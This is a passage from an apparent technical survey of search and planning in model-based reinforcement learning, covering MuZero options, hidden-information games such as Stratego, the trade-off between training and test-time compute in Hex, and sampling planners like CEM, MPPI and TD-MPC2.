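Huang and colleagues compared agents with different maximum option lengths on 26 Atari games. An agent limited to single actions, which is equivalent to MuZero, averaged 923% of the human level. Options of up to three actions raised the average to 1,054%, with better scores in 20 games. Options of up to six actions gave 1,026%, with better scores in 17. In Bank Heist, the score fell from 1,098 with single actions to 950 with options of up to three actions and 907 with options of up to six. Huang and colleagues suggest that the dynamics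 network has trouble learning the effects of many different action sequences.

Options increased the average tree depth from 14.5 steps to 20.7 and 24.9. Depth doesn't fully explain the gains, though, because in the game Hero the average depth fell from 22 to 12 while the score rose from about 13,600 to 19,900. The agents also used options throughout training, so the scores do not show how much of the improvement came from search at test time.

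### Hidden information

In poker or the board game Stratego, each player knows something that the other does not. MuZero was not designed for such games. *SkyNet* (2026) adds beliefs about hidden information to MuZero's planning, and notes that the well-known extensions for chance and small search budgets do not solve the problem of hidden information.

Guessing the hidden cards and searching as usual does not solve this problem, as *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) explains. Suppose a poker player holds two kings. If the search considers only deals in which the player has the kings, the simulated opponent can adapt to them as if it had seen them. It may fold whenever the player bets, and the search then underestimates the value of betting. To avoid this, the search must also include hands that the player doesn't hold but that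 the opponent thinks possible. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible starting hands, whereas Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces.

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Players learn the type of an opposing piece only when it fights. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, built a program called Ataraxos that combines self-play training with search at test time. Its search has four steps:

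1. A belief network, trained on games of self-play, generates likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. For each possible move, the program plays the game forward from these arrangements, up to 40 moves deep, with its move network choosing for both sides.
3. The network estimates the value of each final position, and the program averages these estimates for each possible move.
4. The program shifts probability towards the moves with higher averages and draws its move from the result.

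Training produces the belief network, the policy that plays the games forward and the values at the end. A hand-written simulator applies the rules to work out every position, and the last step is a fixed formula. Ataraxos therefore learns what the opponent may be hiding, but unlike MuZero, it doesn't learn how the game works.

In simplified form, the last step finds the policy π that maximises

Σₐ π(a)Q(a) − 0.02 × KL(π, network policy) − 0.002 × KL(π, random policy)

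where Q(a) is the average value of move a and KL measures how far π departs from another policy. The first penalty keeps the search close to what the network would have done. The second keeps some randomness in the play, which a game of bluffing requires. Without the small second penalty, the new probability of a move is proportional to its old probability times e^(Q/0.02). If the network gives two moves probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the search values them at 0.50 and 0.52, the new probabilities are about 36% and 64%.

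Sokota and colleagues measured the effect of each part in Elo, a rating scale on which a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of about 64%:

| Search | Seconds per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| None, move network only | 0.004 | 2,095 |
| 200 playouts, 10 moves deep | 0.26 | 2,169 |
| 1,000 playouts, 10 moves deep | 0.46 | 2,189 |
| 1,000 playouts, 40 moves deep | 1.26 | 2,218 |
| Same, with beliefs based on random play | 1.07 | 2,148 |
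| Same, without the penalty for leaving the network's policy | 1.26 | 1,733 |

The full search added 123 points but took about 300 times as much computation per move. The smallest search in the table achieved more than half of that gain. The learned beliefs seem to help, although the uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap slightly. The penalty matters most, because without it the search made the program far weaker than its own network by exploiting quirks of the simulated opponent that real opponents did not share. Even with exact rules, a search can go wrong if one of its learned parts is unreliable.

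Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Results in Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces per side, give a rough idea of how much search helps against a person. The network alone beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. With search, the program won a second series by 31 to 14, with 5 draws, although the first series had given him 50 games to study its style. The search can't keep improving indefinitely, since it imitates a single training update.

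Kubíček and Lisý also learned a model of the game itself. Their program, LAMIR, has a dynamics function like MuZero's, except that it takes both players' latent states and both players' actions. A second network function predicts which actions are legal. To keep the search manageable, LAMIR sorts the situations a player could face into a small number of groups and treats each group as a single situation. It then approximately solves the resulting small game with counterfactual regret minimisation, which repeatedly adjusts both players' strategies towards actions that would have done better.

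Kubíček and Lisý tested LAMIR on Goofspiel, a card game in which both players bid for prizes without seeing each other's bids. LAMIR played against a policy trained for the same number of games with RNaD, a model-free method that does not search during play. LAMIR won between 54% and 80% of the games, depending on the number of cards and how it formed its groups. LAMIR also uses a policy trained with RNaD, so much of its advantage probably comes from the search.

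The method does not yet cover chance events, and large or continuous action sets remain a bottleneck. If each player has at most L groups of situations and A actions, a search of depth D can have up to L²A²ᴰ nodes at its last level. With 10 groups and 10 actions, the limit is 10,000 nodes at depth one and a million at depth two.

The strongest recent programs for games with hidden information do not use a learned model of the rules. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) present Obscuro, the first program to play better than people at Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. Its strength comes from new search methods that use the game's known rules. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a policy network to play an online strategy game with hidden information without search. After seven days of self-play training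 on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18.

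## Trading training compute for search

A developer who wants a stronger agent can train it for longer or let it search more before each action. Results from games don't show which is the better use of computation. Search added 123 Elo points to Ataraxos in Stratego, but the network that Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained for Generals.io beat the best human players without any search. To compare training with search, a developer needs to know how much search per move a given amount of extra training can replace. The clearest measurement comes from Hex, a board game with very simple rules.

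### The exchange rate in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, chose Hex partly because the size of the board sets the difficulty of the game. He trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. With copies saved during training, he had 2,800 agents of very different strengths to play against each other. He set perfect play at an Elo rating of zero, using MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

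All the agents trained with search trees of 64 nodes. When they used the same tree size in test matches, the best agents gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute, until they approached perfect play. An agent with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two games in three. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

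Jones then took agents trained on the 9×9 board and varied only the size of the search tree they used when playing, from 1 node to 512. A one-node tree contains just the current position, so the agent relies on its network alone. The agents' strength rose substantially with tree size, following an S-shaped curve. The curve is regular enough that *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) could predict the later part from the earlier part for one agent.

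Many combinations of training and search reach the same strength. Jones found that ten times more training compute replaced about fifteen times the test-time compute, down to the floor of one node, where there is no search left to remove. At constant strength, this means

search per move ∝ (training compute)^−1.18

because 10^1.18 is about 15.

Jones had expected search at test time to take much less computation than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions the agent may meet. This explains why a single move needs so little computation compared with a training run, but not why the rate should be 15 to 10 rather than, say, 50 to 10.

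The rate also changes with playing strength. *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, extended the Hex experiments. Among weak agents, ten times more training reduced the search needed by a factor of slightly more than 40. Among strong agents, it took 40 times more training to reduce search by a factor of about 13. Near perfect play, the trade-off disappeared because agents needed larger search trees as well as larger networks.

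In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, where players try to line up four and five pieces, respectively. Their fitted curve predicts that an agent with twice its opponent's training compute will win about 59% of the time. The same formula gives about 71% for the Hex data. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference but suggested that it may come from the games or the network design.

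All these experiments used games with known rules. With a learned model, a larger search would also accumulate more of the model's errors, so the tradeoff between training and search compute measured in Hex may not hold for MuZero or a robot.

### When extra training pays for itself

Since an agent trains once but searches at every move, extra training pays off after enough moves:

moves to break even = extra training compute / compute saved per move

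Suppose that a developer raises training from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations. At the Hex rate, this cuts the search from 1.5 × 10⁹ to 10⁸ operations per move without changing the agent's strength. The extra training takes 9 × 10¹⁶ operations and saves 1.4 × 10⁹ per move, so it reduces total computation after about 64 million moves. A program that makes one move per second would make that many moves in about two years of continuous play. A robot controller that makes 20 decisions per second would need 37 days, if the same rate applied to it.

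The next tenfold increase in training is much harder to justify. It takes another 9 × 10¹⁷ operations, but search now uses only 10⁸ operations per move, of which the increase saves about 9.3 × 10⁷. It would take almost 10 billion moves to break even, 150 times as many as for the first increase. The break-even point also depends on the rate at which training replaces search. At Epoch AI's rate for strong agents, 40 times more training for 13 times less search, the first step would take about 280 million moves to break even.

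These figures were not measured on a particular agent. According to Jones, evaluating one small network that can play perfectly on the 9×9 board takes about 500,000 operations. With that network, the two search budgets would allow trees of 3,000 and 200 nodes, but he tested no tree larger than 512 nodes.

Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to deployed AI systems in general. Companies that expect heavy use have a reason to train more and keep each answer cheap, whereas someone who needs only a few very good answers can spend more on each. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimises both costs together for language models that generate several answers to a question. For a network with N parameters, D units of training text and k answers, the total is

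compute = 6ND + 2Nk

The best choice was consistently a small network trained on more text than would be ideal if only training compute counted. A small network uses less compute per answer, so the same budget allows more answers.

In tree search, a smaller network also allows a larger tree, but this trade doesn't always improve play. Neumann and Gros gave fully trained Connect Four agents the same number of operations per move, so agents with larger networks had to use smaller trees. Strength still rose with network size at first, but it stopped rising reliably among the largest networks. When the agents had more compute per move, this happened at a larger network size. A good network mattered more than a large tree until the tree became very small.

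A larger network does not always play better. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that playing strength in Checkers and Oware rose with network size and then fell. Many games of Checkers or Oware end in the same few positions, so these positions are unusually common in the training data. The larger networks became better at evaluating these late positions and worse at evaluating the more important early ones. The exchange rate therefore applies only if the developer knows how to turn extra training compute into a better network.

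### Search during training and search when acting

MuZero uses search in three ways. It produces targets for the policy network to learn from, chooses the actions that generate training data, and chooses actions after training. Hamrick and colleagues separated these uses on eight tasks:

- three video games: Ms. Pacman, Hero and Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pacman
- two games of planning: 9×9 Go and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets
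- three simulated control tasks: Acrobot, a running Cheetah and a Humanoid that has to stand up

Hamrick and colleagues discretized the control tasks' continuous actions by allowing five settings for each component. For the Humanoid's 21 components, this gives about 5 × 10¹⁴ possible actions. A search of 50 simulations can try at most 50 actions per decision, so it depends heavily on the policy prior for good candidates.

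The simplest version of the agent looked only one step ahead to produce its learning targets, and acted from the policy network throughout. Its median score was 46.7%, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the full agent. The table gives the scores of three versions that used deeper search in training but none at evaluation, ordered by the last column:

| Task | Search for gathering data | Search for learning targets | Search for both |
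|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 27.7 | −0.1 | 32.6 |
| 9×9 Go | 34.5 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid | 86.2 | 77.3 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban | 0.0 | 69.4 | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pacman | 57.7 | 46.0 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah | 75.7 | 88.8 | 94.8 |
| Minipacman | 104.9 | 67.6 | 96.8 |
| Hero | 109.4 | 91.9 | 100.3 |
| Median | 66.7 | 68.5 | 90.3 |

Scores are normalized so that adding search at evaluation gives 100%. The policy network had gained most of the benefit of search by the end of training. Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found something similar in Ms. Pacman, where MuZero's network learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score when they trained it with a standard method that uses no search.

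Results varied widely between tasks, which the medians do not show. In Sokoban, better data did not help unless the search that produced the learning targets was also deeper. In Acrobot, the agent received no reward unless it also searched while gathering data, because rewards are rare in that task and an agent that never reaches one has nothing to learn from.

Search at evaluation helped most in Acrobot and Go. The median reward in Acrobot rose from 203 to 620. In Go, the agent's win rate against Pachi, a program that plays at a strong amateur level, rose from 40% to 72%, a gain of roughly 230 Elo points.

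Some of the Acrobot gain may come from choosing actions less randomly rather than from looking ahead. The agent without search sampled its actions from the policy. The searching agent also sampled, but its temperature fell almost to zero during training, so by the end it nearly always took the most visited action. Occasional random actions can badly hurt performance when the task is to keep a pendulum upright. Hamrick and colleagues did not include an agent without search that always took the policy's most probable action, which would have separated the two effects.

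The choice of scale can also make a gain look small. In Sokoban, search at evaluation raised the share of puzzles solved from 85% to 97%. This is a gain of 12 points on the table's scale, but failures fell from 15% to 3%.

The search used in training could often be simple. Looking two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees still helped in Go and several other tasks, but they hurt performance in Minipacman. More simulations per decision generally improved the policy, but very large numbers made it worse in many tasks.

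### Larger searches, a perfect model and new mazes

Hamrick and colleagues next took fully trained agents and changed only the search at evaluation. They left out Go and tested the other seven tasks, where the agents had trained with 10 to 50 simulations per decision. MuZero scored 7.4 percentage points higher with its usual search than with no search. With 625 simulations, its median score was 4.7 points below its usual level. Larger searches slightly improved scores on Acrobot and Sokoban, lowered them on Minipacman, and showed no clear trend on the other tasks.

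One possible cause is that errors in the learned model accumulate in large searches. To test this, Hamrick and colleagues replaced the model with the real simulator, which makes no errors. Scores then tended to rise with more simulations in every task except Hero, but the median gain over the usual agent was only about 2 points. The gain was much larger in Ms. Pacman, where the score with 625 simulations was more than double the usual agent's. Part of that gain was unfair, because the simulator contains information that the agent can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

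In Cart Pole, by contrast, He and colleagues found that search was much more effective with the true dynamics, so the value of a better model depends on the task and on how much the policy can still improve.

Changing the search method had a far larger effect than changing the model. Breadth-first search tries every action at one depth before going deeper. The version that Hamrick and colleagues tested ignored the policy prior and chose the action with the highest value found anywhere below it in the search tree. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, using five simulations to try each action once and compare the resulting values was much worse than following the policy without search.

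This is probably because the value function is least accurate for actions the agent rarely takes. If the estimated value of one of five actions is far too high, a search that picks the maximum will choose that action. This form of model exploitation can occur even with a perfect model, because the error is in the value function. MuZero's policy prior and its averaging of value estimates normally reduce the effect of such errors.

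Finally, Hamrick and colleagues tested whether search helps in unfamiliar situations by training Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and testing them on new ones. They found that search could make up for a little missing training, but only with an accurate model. With the learned model, larger searches helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. Searching with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but these agents still scored far below those trained on the new kind of maze. Performance fell even with the simulator at 3,125 simulations.

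### Reconciling the two studies

Jones found that search can replace a great deal of training, while Hamrick and colleagues found that it usually adds little to a trained agent. These results are compatible because the studies tested different kinds of agents. Many of Jones's Hex agents had trained only briefly or had small networks, so search could find much better moves than the network alone. Hamrick and colleagues tested agents at the end of training, when the policy had already learned most of what search could find. In the Hex experiment's terms, these agents were close to the point where search is down to a single node and more training can't reduce it further. Their Go agent still lost more than a quarter of its games, so search could add more there.

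The studies differ more on very large searches. Many Hex agents, which searched with the game's exact rules, still became stronger with trees eight times larger than those used in training. With MuZero's learned model, going from 50 simulations to 625 made no clear difference in most tasks and lowered the median score. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator added little, so model errors explain only part of this lack of improvement. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that extra computation might be better used for further training on data the agent has already collected.

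The Hex study doesn't cover learned models, physical contact or actions that can't be listed, which limits what it shows about continuous control. Hamrick and colleagues searched a learned model of moving bodies, and the Cheetah and Humanoid reached 95% and 88% of the full score without search at evaluation. In both tasks, larger searches clearly improved performance with the real simulator but not with the learned model, which suggests that the model limited the search. However, the experiment used discrete actions and only one amount of training per task, so it can't show how much training a given amount of search would replace, or whether a planner that adjusts continuous actions directly would gain more.

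### Later measurements with learned models

Most later experiments vary either training or search but not both, so we can't use them to calculate how much training a given amount of search can replace. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) used a language model both to predict positions and to evaluate them. Tree search added about 300 Elo points with a fairly small search budget. Searching with learned predictions can therefore be useful, but we can't tell from this result how much extra training would have achieved the same gain.

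In *Evaluating model-based planning and planner amortization for continuous control*, Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) studied simulated walking and running with continuous actions. They combined model predictive control with a learned model and a learned policy that proposed actions. Well-tuned agents without a model were hard to beat, but planning significantly improved performance in difficult settings with several tasks or goals. This resembles the pattern in Hex, where search helps most when agents still have much to learn. Byravan and colleagues also trained a network that matched the planner's performance without searching.

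*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of training and test-time computation separately, and found that agents did better with more of either. The agents proposed several plans, used a model to generate a video of each result, and carried out the best plan. In a task where the agent moves around a building to identify a partly hidden object, a vision-language model succeeded in 50% of episodes alone and in 65% with the best video model. The extra training used videos paired with actions. The paper did not identify combinations of training and test-time computation with equal success rates, which would be needed to calculate an exchange rate between the two.

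The largest study of the training side is by Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*. They trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot, then used them to plan continuous actions toward a goal image. The planner's settings stayed the same, apart from a longer horizon for harder tasks. In simulation, new abilities appeared as training compute increased:

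| Ability | Approximate training compute (operations) |
|---|---|
| Moving the arm to a target pose | 10²⁰ |
| Doing so while holding an object | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Reaching around an obstacle | 10²¹ to 10²² |
| Pushing an object toward a target | 10²² |

The last row uses a lenient measure of success, since a trial counted if the object moved toward its target at all. Even so, no model trained with fewer than about 10²² operations succeeded with the given planner. A much larger search might have helped the weaker models, but Zholus and colleagues did not test this.

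Keeping the planner's settings fixed also doesn't keep test-time compute fixed. The largest model has about 360 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each prediction takes correspondingly more computation. Part of the improvement may therefore come from using more computation for each plan. Planning with the largest model took several seconds even on multiple graphics processors.

Performance also depends on how the training compute is spent. Zholus and colleagues first trained their models on two-step predictions, and small models often beat larger ones in the obstacle task. After they extended the predictions to ten steps in the final phase of training, performance rose steadily with compute.

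*DeepJEPA* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied test-time compute by letting a model refine each predicted step in up to four passes, while keeping the number of candidate plans and the horizon the same. Across five visual control tasks, four passes at every step never gave a higher average success rate than one. A version that learned when to make an extra pass averaged 1.00 to 1.26 passes per step. It matched the best fixed number of passes in one task and beat it in the other four, by at most 3.3 percentage points.

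The 3.3-point gain is weak evidence of an improvement. With 150 episodes per task, it amounts to five episodes, and Jin and colleagues chose the stopping threshold that did best in the same tests. The result for uniform extra computation is more informative, because it shows that a planner can do four times as much prediction without acting any better.

*Scaling Offline RL via Efficient and Expressive Shortcut Models* (2025) reports the closest counterpart outside board games to the trade-off between training and search in Hex. It trains a policy on recorded data to generate actions in several refinement steps. At test time, the agent generates several candidate actions and takes the one that a learned value function rates highest, without predicting future states. Policies trained with less compute could match the best performance by using more refinement steps and candidates, although the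 benefit levelled off. Training and test-time compute can therefore replace each other even without exact rules, at least when the search compares single actions rather than long predicted futures.

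## Sampling action sequences for continuous control

A robot arm with seven motors needs seven numbers at every control step, and each number can take any value within a range. MuZero's tree search can't handle such actions directly, because it gives every possible action its own branch. Many agents for continuous control instead sample whole sequences of actions, score each sequence with the learned model, and shift the next round of samples towards the sequences that scored well.

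### Why a tree cannot list continuous actions

A humanoid has too many possible actions to list, even with only a few settings per component. Drawing actions at random instead is a problem for MuZero, which relies on visit counts and average values and so has to try the same action repeatedly. If each simulation drew a new torque from a continuous range, it would almost never repeat one, so each action tried would have one visit and a value based on a single simulation.

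Tree search also doesn't use the similarity between actions. A good result for a torque of 0.50 doesn't affect the branch for 0.51, although the two torques usually have almost the same effect. Sampling planners fit a bell curve to the promising actions, so a good result at 0.50 also makes 0.51 more likely to be sampled in the next round. This works well as long as similar actions have similar results, but physical contact can make a small change in action produce a very different result.

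### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) is the general scheme in which these planners work. From the current state sₜ, the planner looks for the sequence of H actions with the highest predicted return:

maximise Σᵢ γⁱ R(sₜ₊ᵢ, aₜ₊ᵢ), for i = 0 to H − 1

With a horizon of three, an agent at step 10 plans actions for steps 10, 11 and 12, and executes only the first. At step 11 it observes the new state and plans again for steps 11, 12 and 13. The later actions matter because they show what the first action makes possible, even if the agent later changes them.

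Hansen and colleagues point out that a plan over a finite horizon is only locally optimal in time. If a robot has to step back to get around an obstacle, and the benefit comes after the horizon, the planner counts only the reward lost by stepping back. A longer horizon or a value function at the end of the plan can correct this.

MPC leaves open how to find the best sequence. Two common methods are the cross-entropy method and model predictive path integral control.

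### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method (CEM) keeps a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, for every number in the plan. One round has four steps:

1. Draw N action sequences from the current bell curves.
2. Run each sequence through the model and add up its predicted rewards or costs.
3. Keep the K best sequences, known as the elites.
4. Fit new bell curves to the elites.

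If aₖ is the value of one of these numbers in elite k, the new mean and standard deviation are

μ = (1/K) Σₖ aₖ and σ = √[(1/K) Σₖ (aₖ − μ)²]

After a fixed number of rounds, the agent executes the first action of the final mean sequence.

Suppose the plan is a single number a with a cost of (a − 3)², so the best action is 3. The bell curve starts with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and CEM draws five samples:

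| Sample | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 16 | 6.25 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

With K = 2, CEM keeps 2 and 4, so the new mean is 3 and the new standard deviation is 1. After one round, the mean equals the best action, although none of the samples did, and the next samples will lie closer to it.

This was partly luck, because the two elites lie on opposite sides of the best action. If the last sample had been 0 instead of 4, CEM would have kept 1 and 2, for a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The best action would then be three standard deviations from the mean, so the next round would hardly ever sample near it. Many planners therefore set a minimum standard deviation, which keeps the search from collapsing to a single point but doesn't guarantee that it will recover from an early mistake.

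Basic CEM also wastes samples by drawing the noise for each time step independently. Sixteen equal pushes in random directions, left or right, typically add up to a net push of only four, whereas sixteen pushes in the same direction add up to sixteen. Independent noise therefore makes a simulated robot tremble more often than move. *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020) introduced iCEM, which draws noise that is correlated over time. *Bilinear World Models* (2026) describes a recent implementation that splits independent noise into frequencies f and multiplies each component by f^(−β/2). The noise stays independent when β = 0, but when β = 2, a component with four times the frequency has a quarter of the strength, so the sampled movements are smoother.

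iCEM also carries good sequences over between rounds. In the implementation in *Bilinear World Models*, each new round includes the five best sequences from the previous one and the current mean. With its improvements combined, iCEM solved tasks such as making a humanoid stand up with only 45 sequences per decision. Correlated noise had the largest effect of any single change, and the improvements mattered more when the planner had few samples.

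### Weighting every sample

CEM gives every elite the same weight and ignores the other samples. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages all the samples, with weights that fall exponentially as the cost rises. In its simplest form, the update is

wᵢ = exp(−costᵢ / λ) and new action = Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The parameter λ sets how strongly the average favours the best samples. For the five samples above, λ = 1 gives almost all the weight to 2 and 4, and the new action is 2.95. With λ = 10, the three worse samples together have 44% of the weight, and the new action is 1.92.

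The full formula, as *Soft MPCritic* (2026) presents it, adds a term to the cost J of each sequence:

w = exp(−(1/λ) × [J + (λ/2) Σₜ uₜᵀC⁻¹(uₜ + 2εₜ)])

Here u is the current plan, ε is the noise added to it, and C is the covariance of the noise. MPPI's theory measures departures from a bell curve centred on zero, but the planner samples around its current plan to save computation. The extra term corrects for this difference. If the current plan is 2 and the noise has a variance of 1, a sample of 3 has an extra cost of 4λ and a sample of 1 has none. The term therefore also discourages large actions.

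MPPI comes from optimal control theory, where the classical method works backwards from the end of the task. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015) instead expresses the best action as a weighted average over random trajectories, which a planner can estimate by simulating forward from the current state.

### Planning without derivatives

CEM and MPPI need only a score for each sequence, so they work even if the model or the reward has no useful derivative. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for pressing a button and 0 otherwise. The derivative of this reward is zero almost everywhere, so it does not indicate how to improve the actions. A sampling planner can still find the button if one of its sequences happens to press it. If none does, all the scores are equal and the planner cannot use them to improve its sequences.

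*Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2025) introduced DC-MPC, an agent that rounds its latent state to one of a fixed set of codes. Rounding has no useful derivative, so training requires a workaround, but the MPPI planner needs no derivatives. The model predicts a probability for each next code, and the planner uses the average of the codes weighted by those probabilities, because drawing one at random would add noise to the scores. DC-MPC generally matched TD-MPC2 on 80 simulated control tasks.

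A planner that uses derivatives can compute from one sequence how to adjust every action in it. Sampling planners have to estimate this by comparing many sequences, which becomes harder as the number of actions grows.

### TD-MPC2's planner

TD-MPC2 combines the two sampling methods. Like CEM, it keeps the best sequences and fits new bell curves to them, but it gives the better elites more weight, as in MPPI. It looks for the bell curves that maximise the expected value of

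Σₕ γʰ R(zₜ₊ₕ, aₜ₊ₕ) + γᴴ Q(zₜ₊ₕ′, aₜ₊ₕ′), with h = 0 to H − 1 and h′ = H

where z is the predicted latent state, R is the predicted reward, and Q is a learned estimate of the return after taking a given action in a given state. The horizon H is only three steps. On DMControl, a widely used suite of simulated control tasks, the agent repeats every action once, so a plan covers about six steps of the simulator.

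With such a short horizon, most of the score can come from Q. The discount on DMControl is 0.99. If a task gave a reward of 1 at every step indefinitely, the three discounted rewards would add up to 2.97 and the discounted final value would be 97.03. An error of just over 3% in the final value would outweigh all three rewards. Planning is therefore vulnerable to errors in the value function, and it can cause some of those errors itself.

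At each decision, Hansen and colleagues use these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Sequences per round | 512 |
| Sequences proposed by the policy prior | 24 |
| Elites | 64 |
| Rounds | 6, or 8 for actions with at least 20 components |
| Standard deviation | between 0.05 and 2 |

To generate a sequence, the policy prior chooses an action, the model predicts the next latent state, and the policy chooses again from there. If the policy is good, these 24 sequences give the search strong candidates that random sampling might miss. The search evaluates them the same way as the other samples, so a poor sequence does little harm as long as the model scores it correctly.

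The planner also reuses its previous solution, a technique called a warm start. Suppose the last plan contained actions for steps 10, 11 and 12. After executing the action for step 10, the planner reuses the bell curves for steps 11 and 12 and needs a new starting point only for step 13. The old plan is usually still a good guess because only one step has passed. The version of iCEM in *Bilinear World Models*, however, starts each decision from a mean of zero unless the user supplies a plan.

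After the last round, TD-MPC2 draws its action from the final bell curve for the first step. The planner was designed for continuous actions, and Hansen and colleagues describe extending it to discrete actions as an open problem. They suggest replacing it with a tree search when actions are discrete.

### How the cost grows

The number of predictions per decision is

predictions = sequences × horizon × rounds

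TD-MPC2 evaluates 512 three-step action sequences in each of six rounds, which takes 512 × 3 × 6 = 9,216 model steps per decision, or 12,288 with eight rounds. The planner can evaluate the sequences within a round in parallel, but it must run the rounds one after another.

The number of action components affects how much each round improves the plan, even though it doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the plan's d numbers, with weights of equal size, and the planner gives equal weight to the best 64 of 512 sequences. Each mean then moves in the right direction by about 1.65/√d standard deviations per round. Averaging only 64 elites also gives each mean a random error of about 0.125 standard deviations, regardless of d.

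| Task | Action components | Numbers in a three-step plan | Useful movement per round, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Walker Run | 6 | 18 | 0.39 |
| Humanoid Run | 21 | 63 | 0.21 |
| Dog Run | 38 | 114 | 0.15 |
| HumanoidBench robot | 61 | 183 | 0.12 |

With one action component, the useful movement is almost eight times the random error. With 38 components it is only slightly larger than the error, and with 61 the two are about equal. Using four times as many samples and elites would halve the random error but leave the useful movement unchanged. Real tasks may be easier, because some components usually matter much more than others at any moment.

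The calculation explains why a good starting point becomes more valuable as actions become more complex. It is also consistent with TD-MPC2's use of two extra rounds for large action spaces. Its predecessor, TD-MPC, needed the number of rounds and other settings tuned separately to solve the Dog and Humanoid tasks.

Doubling the planning horizon doubles both the number of predictions and the number of values the planner has to choose. The extra predictions are also the least reliable. A value function avoids the need for a longer horizon if it is accurate enough.

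### What the planner adds to the policy

TD-MPC2's policy network can also act without the planner, so researchers can measure the planner's contribution directly. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares acting with and without the planner throughout training on three simulated running tasks.

On Walker Run, the policy network performed about as well as the planner. On Humanoid Run and Dog Run, the network improved little while the planner achieved high returns. The gap was largest on the tasks with the most action components, where sampling is hardest. Having more components makes it difficult to search well, but it can also leave the policy with more mistakes for the search to correct.

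Wang, Guo and colleagues also compared the predicted value of the planner's final sequence with the average predicted value of the policy's proposals. The difference kept growing during training on Humanoid Run and Dog Run but stayed small on Walker Run. Returns in the simulator confirm that much of the improvement was real. The predicted values alone would be weak evidence, since a planner that exploits errors in the model can also produce large predicted improvements.

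The gap arises from how TD-MPC2 trains its policy network, which learns to choose actions with a high Q value rather than to imitate the plans. Q estimates the return that this network would achieve, so the planner scores the end of each sequence as if the weaker network would act from then on. This can distort its choice between sequences.

Bootstrapped MPC (BMPC) keeps TD-MPC2's planner and trains the policy to imitate it. The planner and the policy both output a normal distribution for each action component, so the training loss can directly measure how much they differ. The improved policy then proposes better action sequences to the planner, and the planner's output becomes a better target for the policy. MuZero's policy and tree search improve each other in the same way.

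The planner's solutions become outdated as the policy improves, but recomputing them for every training example would be very slow. BMPC recomputes the solutions for only 20 examples after every tenth update and stores the results. Ten updates use 2,560 examples, so BMPC recomputes solutions for about 0.8% of them, which adds 10–20% to the training time.

After this training, the policy network performed nearly as well as the planner, even on the Dog and Humanoid tasks. The planner also improved. On seven tasks with these two bodies, BMPC needed an average of 90,000 simulator steps to reach a return of 795, about 90% of its final level, while TD-MPC2 needed 360,000. On Dog Walk, BMPC took 0.87 hours to reach 90% of the final return, compared with 2.03 for TD-MPC2. On Walker Walk, where TD-MPC2's policy had less room to improve, both agents took about the same time.

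In further experiments on Dog Run and Humanoid Run, the improvement came from the value function. Performance did not improve when Wang, Guo and colleagues used the imitating policy only to propose sequences, either alone or together with the original policy. It rose when the value function also learned from the imitating policy, and rose further when the value function learned from returns predicted with the current policy and model instead of older recorded actions. The planner could already find good sequences, but it needed better estimates of the return that would follow them.

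These results help explain why search seems to matter much more for TD-MPC2 than it did for MuZero in the experiments by Hamrick and colleagues. MuZero's policy had learned from the search, whereas TD-MPC2's had not, so planning could still improve its actions considerably. Once the policy does learn from the planner, most of the difference between acting with and without planning disappears in continuous control too. The planner is still useful for training the policy, which can then act without it and with much less delay.

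The comparison covers simulated tasks on which the agents had trained. It doesn't show whether the policy would perform as well as the planner in a new situation, where the policy would have had no plans to imitate.

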